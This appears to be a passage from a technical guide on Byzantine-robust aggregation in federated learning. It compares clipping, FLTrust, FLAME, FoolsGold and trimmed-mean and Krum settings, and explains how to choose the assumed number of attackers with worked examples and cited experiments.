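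The added 1 also keeps the threshold from falling below 1, which can be too high for models with small updates. In five of the six tasks that Andrew and colleagues measured, the 90th percentile of whole-update lengths never rose above 3.6, and no single entry can be larger than its update's length. In such models, the threshold can miss entries many times their normal size.

### How far Byzantine clients can drag the threshold

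If a share α of the clients is Byzantine, those clients can raise the threshold without limit by always exceeding it when α > 1 − γ, or drive it towards zero by always staying below it when α > γ.

| Target quantile γ | Share needed to raise the threshold without limit | Share needed to drive it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 0.8 (default for clipping) | more than 20% | more than 80% |
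| 0.98 (default for zeroing) | more than 2% | more than 98% |

A smaller Byzantine share α can only move the threshold to a different quantile of the honest updates' lengths, between (γ − α)/(1 − α) and γ/(1 − α). With γ = 0.8 and 10 per cent Byzantine clients, the threshold settles between the 78th and 89th percentiles of those lengths, which does little harm.

The learning rate determines how fast a larger share of Byzantine clients can raise the threshold. With 30 per cent Byzantine clients, the default clipping radius grows by 2 per cent a round and takes 115 rounds to increase tenfold. With 10 per cent, the zeroing estimate increases tenfold in only 13 rounds. Both fall slowly, by about 4 per cent a round when every update is within the threshold. A starting radius ten times too high therefore leaves the clipping step ineffective for most of the first 58 rounds. Andrew and colleagues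 recommend starting low to limit the noise they add for privacy, but a low start also helps robustness.

These limits follow from the formula. Andrew and colleagues designed the method for privacy and did not test it with clients that try to move the threshold. In their version, each client clips its own update and reports one bit indicating whether the update was within C. A Byzantine client can lie about the bit and skip the clipping, so a server that sees individual updates should compute the bits and clip the updates itself. If the updates are encrypted, the server needs other checks.

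The median, γ = 0.5, is the hardest quantile for malicious clients to shift. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the median update length in one round becomes the clipping radius for the next. TensorFlow recommends 0.8 because a very low quantile may require a higher server learning rate, but adds that the exact value matters little if the operator tunes the learning rates. Median clipping also seems to reduce performance only modestly when there are no attackers. In tests with a little privacy noise, Andrew and colleagues found that it did about as well as the best fixed radius on five of six tasks. On the second Stack Overflow task, it scored 51.5, compared with 56.1 for the best fixed radius.

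However, any fixed quantile can leave a lasting error. Suppose the model has reached its best value and three honest clients send updates of −1, −1 and 2. Their average is 0, so the model should not move. If the cutoff is the median length, which is 1, clipping reduces the 2 to 1. The average becomes −0.33, and the model moves away from its best value. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of the same kind of bias and shows that changing the quantile during training can control it.

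### Centered clipping

Plain clipping measures each update from zero, so the radius has to be about as long as an honest update even when all honest updates nearly agree. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measure from a reference point v instead and clip only the difference, to a radius τ:

```
new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)
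```

By default, v starts as the previous round's aggregate, and the server applies the formula once. It can also repeat the formula, using each result as the next reference point. One iteration takes about as much computation as an average. The seven clients' updates show how much depends on the starting point and the radius:

| Starting v | τ | After 1 iteration | After 3 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
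| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 8.06 | 8.06 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.64 | 8.93 |

A good starting point and a moderate radius give a result close to the honest average of 1.07. With τ = 0.01, the output barely moves from its starting point, so the server keeps repeating the previous round's step. With τ = 100, the rule is the plain mean. In the last row, the starting point is a previous aggregate that an attack has already spoiled. Each iteration can move v by at most τ, so a small radius limits how far Byzantine clients can pull the output away and how far honest clients can pull it back. If the server iterates until v stops moving, a very large τ gives the mean and a very small one gives roughly the geometric median.

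The theory is of little help in choosing τ. For a Byzantine share α of at most 0.1, the proof uses

```
τ² = 4(1 − α)(4ρ² + 4B²/3) / (√3 · α)
```

where ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates and B is the starting point's distance from the honest average. An operator knows none of the three. With α = 0.1 and B = ρ, the formula gives a τ of about 10.5ρ. In the example, that is 3.2 and leads to an output of 1.5, much worse than with τ = 0.5. The guarantee itself is also loose, as it allows a squared error of up to 4,000αρ² after any number of iterations. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

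They also report that τ hardly matters. Training on small photographs with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, they got good accuracy with τ at 0.1, 10 and 1,000. But a radius of 1,000 probably clipped almost nothing, which suggests that the attacks used updates of normal length and that the plain mean might have worked too. All the clients also drew their data from the same source. A more informative test had no Byzantine clients. Sixteen clients trained on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Both medians and Krum reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, while centered clipping was unaffected. Clipped updates still contribute to the aggregate, so the rare digits kept some influence.

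Centered clipping can miss shifts smaller than τ that point the same way in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule that ignores earlier rounds can guarantee against this damage, because within a single round the shift can't be distinguished from the honest clients' noise. They propose using momentum, where each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out honest noise but not a constant shift. This requires the same clients to take part round after round, which is more practical for hospitals than for phones. Momentum also changes the right τ. At a momentum of 0.9, one of the two common formulas produces vectors ten times as long as the other, so an operator should check which formula a library's default τ is meant for.

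### Comparing updates with the server's own data

FLTrust takes its reference from outside the federation. The server holds a small, clean "root dataset", such as 100 examples that staff have collected and labelled, and trains on it in every round like a client. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, then use the server's own update as follows:

1. Compute each client's trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's. Set negative scores to zero.
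2. Rescale every client's update to the length of the server's update.
3. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and four clients send (2, 0), (3, 3), (0, 2) and (−50, 0). Their scores are 1, 0.71, 0 and 0, and the aggregate is (0.88, 0.29). The fourth client's attack has no effect, but neither does the third client's update, which may come from an honest client with data that the root dataset lacks. The cutoff is fixed at a right angle, so an operator can change only the data used to compute the server's update.

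FLTrust can work when most clients are Byzantine, because the server does not rely on a majority of clients to tell which updates are honest. With 100 clients and digits spread unevenly among them, Cao and colleagues found that the model was about as accurate as FedAvg without an attack when up to 90 per cent of clients were Byzantine. On the other datasets, under an attack they designed against FLTrust, the model matched that standard only up to a limit of between 40 and 60 per cent, or slightly above. The root dataset could not replace the clients, since a digit recogniser trained on it alone had an error rate of 21 per cent, against 5 per cent for FLTrust.

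The root dataset can be small, but it has to be representative. Cao and colleagues drew an increasing share of it from a single class and measured the error rate, first without an attack and then under their own attack with 20 per cent of clients Byzantine. Each cell gives the two rates in that order.

| Share of the root dataset from one class | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
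| Balanced (10%; 12.5% for tissue) | 5% / 6% | 11% / 14% | 18% / 20% | 10% / 13% |
| 40% | 6% / 8% | 12% / 16% | 18% / 27% | 11% / 14% |
| 60% | 8% / 13% | 15% / 90% | 21% / 68% | 13% / 89% |
| 80% | 11% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 13% / 89% |
| 100% | 80% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 89% / 89% |

When 60 per cent of FLTrust's root dataset comes from one type of tissue, the model looks nearly normal until it is attacked, when it becomes useless. A test without an attack would therefore miss the problem. A likely cause is that the biased root dataset lowers honest clients' trust scores. FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, so lower honest scores give more weight to each Byzantine client that still scores above zero.

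Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, for instance because the operator took it from the internet. Fang and colleagues had earlier proposed a different use of server-held data, testing updates and removing those that seem harmful, but Cao and colleagues report that this was ineffective in many cases.

### FLAME: the majority cluster

Some older filters sort updates into two clusters and reject the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if no client is Byzantine, such a filter may throw out many honest updates for nothing. An attacker can also plant several different backdoors at once, and some of them may land in the same cluster as the honest updates. FLAME, their defence against backdoors, avoids a fixed number of clusters:

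1. Compute the angle between every pair of clients' models.
2. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers, with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1. At most one cluster can be that large. Drop every client outside it.
3. Clip the remaining updates to the median length of all n updates, including those of the dropped clients.
4. Average them with equal weights and add random noise to every parameter.

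The minimum cluster size is the crucial setting, and it assumes an honest majority whose models point in similar directions. With seven clients, the cluster must contain at least four, so FLAME may drop three honest hospitals in every round because their patients differ from those at the other hospitals. The operator also has to decide what the server does when no cluster is that large. FLAME's pseudocode compares whole models, although the paper's text refers to updates. All clients start a round from the same parameters, so the angles between their models are much smaller than the angles between their updates, and comparing models can drop different clients than comparing updates.

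A backdoor that closely follows the majority's direction and length gets through the first three steps, and FLAME relies on the noise to remove it. Nguyen and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to S·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where S is the clipping radius and ε and δ are privacy parameters; lower values of ε and δ mean more noise. They prove that enough noise removes backdoors, but part of the proof covers only linear models. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 4.8 times S. For McMahan and colleagues' digit recogniser, the noise vector would be about 6,200 times the maximum length of a clipped update. A usable model of that size needs a far higher ε, which makes the formal guarantee very weak.

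### FoolsGold: a penalty on similarity

FoolsGold treats similarity to other clients as a bad sign, whereas Krum and FLAME treat it as a good one. It targets Sybils, which are fake clients controlled by a single attacker. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than the updates of honest clients with different data do. The server adds up each client's past updates, computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' totals, and reduces a client's weight as its highest similarity to any other client increases.

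The penalty can reduce honest clients' weights more than an attacker's. Suppose two hospitals in one city treat similar patients, and their similarity is 0.9, while a lone attacker's highest similarity to any other client is 0.2. In the basic form of the penalty, a client's weight is one minus its highest similarity, so each hospital gets 0.1 and the attacker gets 0.8. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), which proposed the rule, called FoolsGold, acknowledges that it may wrongly penalise honest clients and adds a "pardoning" step for those that resemble Sybils. That step probably helps less when honest clients resemble each other. The paper recommends combining FoolsGold with a defence against a limited number of attackers, which would also cover the lone attacker.

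*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found FoolsGold much more resistant to Sybils than FedAvg in a test on small photographs, but noted that its computation grows with the square of the number of clients. FoolsGold needs each client's history, so it rarely suits phones. It is also a poor fit for any federation whose clients have similar data.

### Choosing a cutoff rule

For most servers, clipping updates to their median length is a sensible first choice because it needs no f̂, keeps every client in the average and limits how much any client can change the model in one round. FLTrust is worth the extra work if the operator can collect a representative root dataset. The other rules suit narrower threats.

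| Rule | What the operator sets | Honest clients lose out when… | Bad updates get in when… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clipping | C | they have much data, train for longer and send long updates | the updates are shorter than C |
| Adaptive clipping | γ, η, starting radius | they are among the longest 1 − γ, even in a clean round | more than 1 − γ of clients keep sending long updates |
| Zeroing | γ, η, starting estimate, multiplier, increment | a single entry exceeds the threshold, which costs them the whole update | damage is spread over many moderate entries |
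| Centered clipping | τ, starting point, iterations | their updates lie farther than τ from the reference point | small shifts add up over many rounds |
| FLTrust | The root dataset | they hold data that the root dataset lacks | they point roughly the same way as the server's update |
| FLAME | Minimum cluster size, noise | they belong to a minority with different data | a backdoor closely follows the majority |
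| FoolsGold | Strength of the similarity penalty | they resemble each other | the attacker works alone or varies its updates |

### Setting the cutoff from a pilot run

A clean pilot run shows how long honest updates are. The following procedure builds on the one that Andrew and colleagues used to find a range of fixed radii:

1. Choose pilot clients that the operator can vouch for. Use the same model, client learning rate and amount of local training as in the real run, because all of these change the lengths.
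2. Train without a cutoff for as many rounds as the real run will take. For every client and round, record the update's length, its largest entry and its distance from the previous aggregate. These are the measurements needed for C, the zeroing threshold and τ.
3. Find the lowest 10th percentile and the highest 90th percentile of the lengths over all rounds. Pick five candidates between them at equal ratios. For character recognition, with a range of 0.28 to 0.85, these are 0.28, 0.37, 0.49, 0.64 and 0.85.
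4. Train with each candidate, retuning the server learning rate each time. Compare the accuracy with that of the run without a cutoff, and keep the smallest radius with an acceptable clean cost.
5. Check how often the server clips each client. A client that it clips in almost every round probably has unusual data, and average accuracy may not show what the model loses.
6. Fix the radius if the lengths have stabilised. Otherwise, let it follow the median.

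Google's keyboard team did something similar when it trained with privacy noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that the estimated median length stabilised for a British English model, so the team could fix the radius at 5. The team's adaptive run for a German model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. The paper attributes this kind of failure to heavy noise early in training, so it is less of a concern for a server that adds no noise.

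The procedure depends on the pilot clients being honest. In the example, the six honest updates have a median length of 1.05 and a 90th percentile of 1.3. If the seventh client joins the pilot and sends an update of length 50, the 90th percentile jumps to 20.8, but the median rises only to 1.1. An operator who can't vouch for every pilot client should therefore set the cutoff as a multiple of the median, and take the multiple from a run on public data. Splitting the pilot clients into two groups and comparing their percentiles can also expose a single bad client, though not one that sends updates only slightly longer than normal.

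A Byzantine client can also behave well throughout the pilot and attack later. The cutoff will then be right for honest updates, but it will not stop a backdoor whose updates stay below it. If a client planted a backdoor during the pilot using updates of normal length, the operator cannot detect it from the recorded lengths and should not start the real run from the pilot model.

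## Deciding how many Byzantine clients to assume

The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all depend on f̂, which the operator must set without knowing f. In the seven-client example, f̂ = 1 was right because only one client sent 50. Suppose the client that sent 1.4 now also sends 50, while f̂ stays at 1. The trimmed mean discards 0.8 and one of the 50s, but keeps the other 50 and returns (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 50)/5 = 10.84. The five honest updates average 1.0. With f̂ = 2, the trimmed mean would return 1.1.

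The same wrong setting does not hurt every rule:

| Rule, with f̂ = 1 where it applies | Output when two clients send 50 |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 10.84 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 6 | 9.17 |
| Krum | 1.0 |
| Bulyan | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.1 |

Multi-Krum averages six of the seven updates, so it must include at least one of the two 50s. Krum still selects an honest update because it scores each update by its distances to its four nearest neighbours, and every honest update has four honest neighbours.

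Krum also fails if f̂ is further off. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, three Byzantine clients send 101, 301 and 301, and f̂ is 0. Krum counts five neighbours, but each honest update has only three honest neighbours, so its score must include the squared distances to two Byzantine updates and comes to about 100,000. The update of 101 scores about 80,000, and Krum selects it because that is the lowest score. The same attack would work with Byzantine values a thousand times as large.

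### When f̂ is too low

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic theory of what happens when f̂ is wrong. They prove that for every positive f̂ there is a rule that is robust against f̂ Byzantine clients but not (f, κ)-robust for any larger f, whatever the value of κ. Their example is the trimmed mean. Suppose n − f honest clients send 0 and f Byzantine clients send 1. The honest updates have zero variance, so (f, κ)-robustness requires an output of exactly 0. The trimmed mean removes only f̂ of the ones, along with f̂ zeros, and returns (f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂).

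A second theorem extends this to training. Every honest client has the same error, w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, so the honest clients agree completely. The Byzantine clients send numbers that grow with the round number t. Enough of these survive the trimming to push w to at least t(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂), and no fixed learning rate prevents this. With seven clients, f = 2 and f̂ = 1, the bound is t/5, so w reaches at least 20 after 100 rounds and 200 after 1,000.

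These theorems show that such a rule exists for each f̂, but not that every rule fails once f exceeds f̂. The two medians, for example, have no f̂ and are robust for any f below n/2. Chen and colleagues conclude from the theorems that f should never be underestimated. This advice is sound for the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which can fail with just one attacker more than f̂.

### When f̂ is too high

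A rule that withstands f̂ Byzantine clients also withstands fewer, with the same κ. The extra caution has a price, however. If f̂ is at least f, Chen and colleagues prove that no rule built to withstand f̂ Byzantine clients can have a κ below

```
f̂ / (n − f − f̂)
```

The proof is the same as the earlier one for the floor of f/(n − 2f), except that f̂ clients, rather than f, disagree with the rest. The rule has to ignore all f̂ of them in case they are Byzantine, even if the f clients that are actually Byzantine are among the majority.

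More training does not remove this error. For example, if four of 16 honest clients have data that favour a parameter value of −1 and the other twelve have data that favour 0, the best common value is −0.25. With f̂ = 4, a rule that meets the definition must return exactly what the twelve agree on in every round. If the model settles, it therefore settles at 0, and the other four clients have no influence even though they are honest. In general, the squared gradient that remains after training can be as large as the ratio times G², the measure of heterogeneity, so a high f̂ can cause more error when clients' data differ more.

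The ratio is better for comparing settings than for predicting an error. Chen and colleagues also construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times the ratio, and their proof for training multiplies this by another 90. The guaranteed error and the unavoidable error therefore grow in the same way with f̂, but the guaranteed error can be up to 7,560 times larger.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already studied the case where no client is Byzantine. Chen and colleagues list that paper's values for κ as f̂/(n − f̂) for the trimmed mean, which is the lowest possible, and 1 for the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median has the same κ as a trimmed mean with the largest possible f̂. With 16 clients, κ is 0.33 for a trimmed mean with f̂ = 4, 0.78 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median.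 An operator who picks a median to avoid choosing f̂ therefore accepts about the largest loss of no-attack accuracy that any choice of f̂ would have caused.

f̂ matters less for Krum because Krum keeps only one update whatever f̂ is. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit of 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂) for Krum. With 16 honest clients, this limit rises only from 6 to 10.7 as f̂ goes from 0 to 7.

### An experiment with 16 clients

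Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images equally among 16 clients and trained a 20-layer network with the trimmed mean at every f̂ from 0 to 7. They did this with no Byzantine clients and with four that sent random noise. A parameter α set how much the mix of classes differed between clients, with large differences at 0.1 and almost none at 10. The table gives the ratio from the theory and the accuracy in per cent, for which guessing would score 10.

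| f̂ | Ratio, f = 0 | Differing data, f = 0 | Similar data, f = 0 | Ratio, f = 4 | Differing data, f = 4 | Similar data, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | – | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 62.28 | 79.45 | – | 12.85 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 53.01 | 79.63 | – | 9.17 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 51.87 | 78.28 | – | 11.46 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 0.50 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
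| 5 | 0.45 | 47.25 | 77.67 | 0.71 | 49.83 | 75.77 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 45.27 | 77.91 | 1.00 | 47.65 | 74.35 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 1.40 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

With four attackers and differing data, raising f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine clients, from 3 to 4 increases accuracy from 11.46 to 54.58 per cent. Setting f̂ one too high lowers accuracy by about 5 points, and setting it three too high lowers it by about 11. Without attackers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowers accuracy by 22 points when data differ strongly, 4 points at an intermediate α of 1, and only about 2 points when data are similar.

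The loss does not follow the ratio closely. When clients' data differ and there are no attackers, the largest single drop, 9 points, comes between f̂ = 1 and f̂ = 2, where the ratio hardly changes. An operator who hopes that a small f̂ will cause little loss should test that first.

Oddly, when f̂ = 4 and the clients' data differ, the model in the table does better with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the trimmed mean discards eight values per parameter either way. When four of those values are noise from attackers, it loses only four of the twelve honest values, but without attackers it loses eight of sixteen.

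Chen and colleagues tested only one rule and a crude attack, and they report no repeat runs, so differences of a point or less mean little. The noise was also a weak test of a low f̂. Each noise value is equally likely to be positive or negative, so with f̂ = 3 a large one gets past the trimming only if all four have the same sign, which happens for one parameter in eight. That was enough to ruin the model, but attackers who agreed on a direction could get large values past the trimming for every parameter.

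At f̂ = 4 the trimmed mean removes nearly all of the noise, so we learn little from the experiment about attacks that stay closer to honest updates. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these can do harm even when f̂ is correct. Its experiments also used CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, and the Byzantine clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by four. A trimmed mean with the correct f̂ reached 84 per cent accuracy when four clients were Byzantine and about 64 per cent when eight were. Multi-Krum, also correctly set, reached 90 and 88 per cent. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that two older attacks become much more effective once the attacker adjusts them to the variation in clients' data.

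### How likely an attack must be

The experiment allows a rough calculation of when f̂ = 4 is worth its clean cost. Suppose there will be either four attackers or none, and the operator must choose between f̂ = 4 and f̂ = 0. The robust setting gives the higher expected accuracy if the probability of an attack exceeds

```
clean cost / (clean cost + accuracy saved under attack)
```

When clients have similar data, the loss without an attack is 2.3 points and the gain under attack is 65.8, so the threshold is 3.4 per cent. When their data differ strongly, the loss is 17.1 points and the gain is 44.6, which raises the threshold to 28 per cent. Many federations of hospitals would consider their actual risk far lower than that.

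The calculation assumes that a ruined model goes into use. But an attack as crude as random noise is obvious, so the operator may lose only the computing time and have to train again, which raises the threshold. A subtler attack that causes a 10-point loss and goes unnoticed could matter more, but it is also less certain how much of that loss a robust rule would prevent.

### When the server samples clients

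If every client takes part in every round, f is constant. If the server samples clients, f varies from round to round, so f̂ has to cover rounds that include more Byzantine clients than average.

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server draws ten per round. The average sample contains one Byzantine client. The probability that it contains exactly k follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

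```
P(k) = C(10, k) · C(90, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives a 33.0 per cent chance of no Byzantine clients in a round, 40.8 per cent of one and 20.2 per cent of two. These add up to 94.0 per cent, so the other 6.0 per cent of rounds have more than two. The chance that f never exceeds f̂ = 2 in 100 rounds is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent.

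| f̂ | f exceeds f̂ in a given round | At least once in 100 rounds | At least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.82% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 0.067% | 6.5% | 49% |

With ten clients in the sample, f̂ cannot go above 4. About half of all 1,000-round runs will include at least one round in which half or more of the sample is Byzantine, and no aggregation rule can guarantee a good result in such a round. Attackers who work together can count how many of them the server has picked and behave well until then.

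Larger samples are the best remedy. If the server draws 50 of the 100 clients, f cannot exceed 10, so f̂ = 10 is always enough. The larger sample also improves the ratio f̂/(n − f − f̂), which in an average round is 10/35 = 0.29, compared with 4/5 = 0.8 for a sample of ten with f̂ = 4.

The same holds for phones. Suppose 10 per cent of the clients in a very large population are Byzantine. If the server samples ten clients per round, more than a fifth of the sample is Byzantine in 7 per cent of rounds. If it samples 100, this happens in 0.08 per cent of rounds, which still makes it more likely than not to happen at least once in 1,000 rounds. With 100 clients per round and f̂ = 25, the chance that the number of Byzantine clients exceeds f̂ at least once in 1,000 rounds is 0.4 per cent.

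*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, a 2024 paper by Allouah and co-authors, analyses sampling. According to Chen and colleagues, its convergence result requires f̂ divided by the sample size to be strictly greater than the Byzantine share of the whole population. In the first example, f̂ = 1 makes the two equal and so fails the condition, while f̂ = 2 meets it. The condition is only a minimum, because the table shows that a run with f̂ = 2 will almost certainly include rounds with three or more Byzantine clients.

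### Methods that estimate f or do without it

Several recent methods are designed to work without the operator choosing f̂. They rely instead on an assumption about how honest and Byzantine updates differ.

In *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, Yang and Imam (2025) propose ArKrum, which estimates f by looking for a gap in the distances between updates. For each update, the server sorts the squared distances to the others and finds the point that best divides them into a near group and a far group. The size of the far group becomes the estimate, f̂. The server then computes Krum scores, takes the update with the lowest score and averages the n − f̂ updates closest to it.

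rKrum, an earlier version of ArKrum, tended to underestimate f when updates were extreme. Suppose five honest clients send values from 0.8 to 1.2 and two Byzantine clients send 50 and 5,000. The squared distances from 1.0 to the two Byzantine values are 2,401 and about 25 million. The best division separates the 25 million from everything else, so rKrum estimates one Byzantine client instead of two. ArKrum therefore first drops any distance that exceeds the median distance by more than the median exceeds the smallest distance.

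ArKrum assumes that n is greater than 2f + 2 and, in effect, that the gap between honest and Byzantine updates is wider than any gap among honest ones. There is a best way to divide the updates even when every client is honest, so ArKrum may well discard unusual honest clients when there are no Byzantine ones. Yang and Imam found it about as accurate as Krum and Multi-Krum in most cases, but they tested it with 48 of 100 clients Byzantine, the most Krum can tolerate. Their test therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy ArKrum loses when every client is honest.

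The Bayesian method from Karakulev and colleagues gives each client a probability πᵢ of being honest. The server repeats two steps until the values settle. It computes the mean and variance of the updates, weighted by these probabilities, and then recalculates each probability:

```
new πᵢ = 1 / (1 + ((n − Σπ)/Σπ) · 1/p(uᵢ))
```

Here p(uᵢ) is the height of a bell curve at the update's distance from the current mean. The estimate of f is n − Σπ, which can change from round to round as attackers come and go. The method assumes that most clients are honest and that their distances from the mean fit one bell curve. Honest hospitals with unusual patients don't fit that curve and may receive low probabilities of being honest.

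In tests with 20 clients, the method matched Multi-Krum under the reversed updates without needing the number of Byzantine clients as an input. It also matched FedAvg when there were no Byzantine clients. These are the most encouraging results of the three methods, although the data differed much less from client to client than in Chen and colleagues' hardest setting.

If implemented as printed, the algorithm computes the plain mean. It starts by setting every πᵢ to 1, which makes n − Σπ zero, so the formula returns 1 for every client in every step. The published accuracies show that the software that produced them must work differently. The height of the bell curve also depends on the scale of the updates, so multiplying all of them by ten changes the probabilities.

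FedLAW learns the clients' weights along with the model. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, which the ICLR conference published in 2026, describe a round with two exchanges:

1. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to build a trial model.
2. The server sends out the trial model, and the clients return their error and gradient on it.
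3. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average and lowers the weights of those that report large errors.
4. It keeps the s largest weights, caps each at t and makes them add up to one. It then updates the model with them.

In FedLAW, choosing s means choosing f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine clients, because the server excludes at least n − s clients. With s = n − f̂ and t = 1/(n − f̂), FedLAW picks f̂ clients to drop and weights the others equally. Its proof requires n to be at least 2f + 2 and Byzantine updates to have norms no larger than the largest honest norm, so the operator also needs a clipping radius.

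Step 3 relies on clients to report their own errors. A Byzantine client can claim an error of zero, while an honest hospital with difficult cases gets less weight for reporting a large one. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee that covers false error reports. They also observe that the weights usually settle within 20 rounds, and in their theory the server adjusts them in ever smaller steps. A client that turns Byzantine later may therefore keep much of its weight.

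With 200 clients, 40 per cent of them training on wrong labels, FedLAW reached 70.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 62.2 per cent for the next-best method, Bulyan. But Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to withstand f Byzantine ones. For 80 Byzantine clients that is 323, far more than the 200 in this test, so its guarantee did not apply. FedLAW is meant for institutions that take part in every round and is poorly suited to phones.

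An operator who has some basis for choosing f̂ can use these methods as a check. The server aggregates with a fixed f̂ and also logs the Bayesian estimate of f. An estimate that stays above f̂ round after round is worth investigating, because either there are more Byzantine clients than expected or the honest ones differ too much to fit a single bell curve.

### A procedure for choosing f̂

1. Count the clients that could fail together. If three of 16 hospitals use the same scanner software, one faulty release produces three Byzantine clients, and one unrelated failure makes four. For phones, start from a share of the population. It will usually be lower than in the experiments above, and Karakulev and colleagues themselves note that high shares may be unrealistic.
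2. If the server samples clients, use the hypergeometric formula to find the smallest f̂ that f is unlikely to exceed at any time in the run. A limit of 1 per cent over all rounds is reasonable. If that f̂ would have to be n/2 or more, draw larger samples.
3. Measure the clean cost. Divide public data as unevenly as the clients' real data are likely to be, and train with f̂ = 0, with the candidate value and with one or two values in between. Repeat each run with different random seeds, and record the accuracy for each client as well as the average.
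4. Simulate f̂ attackers that all push in the same direction, and work out how likely an attack must be for the candidate to pay off. If the clean cost is too high, try another rule before lowering f̂ below the number from step 1.
5. Repeat the simulation with f̂ + 1 attackers to see how badly the rule fails, and consider clipping updates to their median length first. In the example with two clients that send 50, the median length is 1.1. Clipping to that length before the trimmed mean, still with f̂ = 1, changes the output from 10.84 to 1.04.
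6. Write f̂ into the configuration explicitly, since software may assume zero by default, as the open-source framework Flower does for Krum. Go back to step 1 whenever clients join or leave, or several of them adopt the same software.

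## Checking the rule against the number and size of the clients

A well-chosen f̂ is no use if the federation has too few clients for the rule to withstand f̂ Byzantine ones. A data-weighted rule can also fail because one client holds so much data that the others cannot outweigh it. Both problems are common among hospitals. *FLamby* (2022), a collection of seven medical datasets that keep their original division between institutions, contains no federation with more than six clients. An operator can check for both before training, using only a list of clients and the number of examples each holds.

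### The count check

The minimum client numbers given earlier for each rule determine the largest f̂ that a federation can use:

| Clients | Coordinate-wise or geometric median | Krum, Multi-Krum, or a trimmed mean that differs from the median | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

With four clients and f̂ = 1, the trimmed mean averages the two middle values and so equals the median. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, compared the two rules in 500 such runs and got identical results every time. The two rules are also equal with six clients and f̂ = 2.

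Krum runs with four clients and f̂ = 1, but each score then covers only one neighbour. The two updates closest to each other always tie for the lowest score, so the order of the client list may decide which one Krum selects. Suppose three honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, and a Byzantine client sends 1.45. The last two values are the closest pair, so Krum outputs either 1.3 or 1.45, although the honest average is 1.03. The version of Krum that counts one more neighbour has a proof for four clients, but its upper limit on κ is 8.7, which is a weak guarantee.

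Malkani treats centered clipping as valid whenever fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. But the clipping radius comes from a proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that covers a Byzantine share of at most 10 per cent, so there must be at least ten clients for the proof to cover one Byzantine client. Centered clipping may also work in smaller federations, but this proof does not establish that.

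### Four aircraft operators

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested these rules on simulated jet engines from NASA. Four clients with 50 engines each trained a small network to predict how many operating cycles an engine had left. Two clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. The attackers multiplied their updates by −10. The table gives the typical prediction error in cycles, averaged over five random seeds.

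| | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | Krum, f̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clients, no attack | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 4 clients, 1 attacker | 84.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
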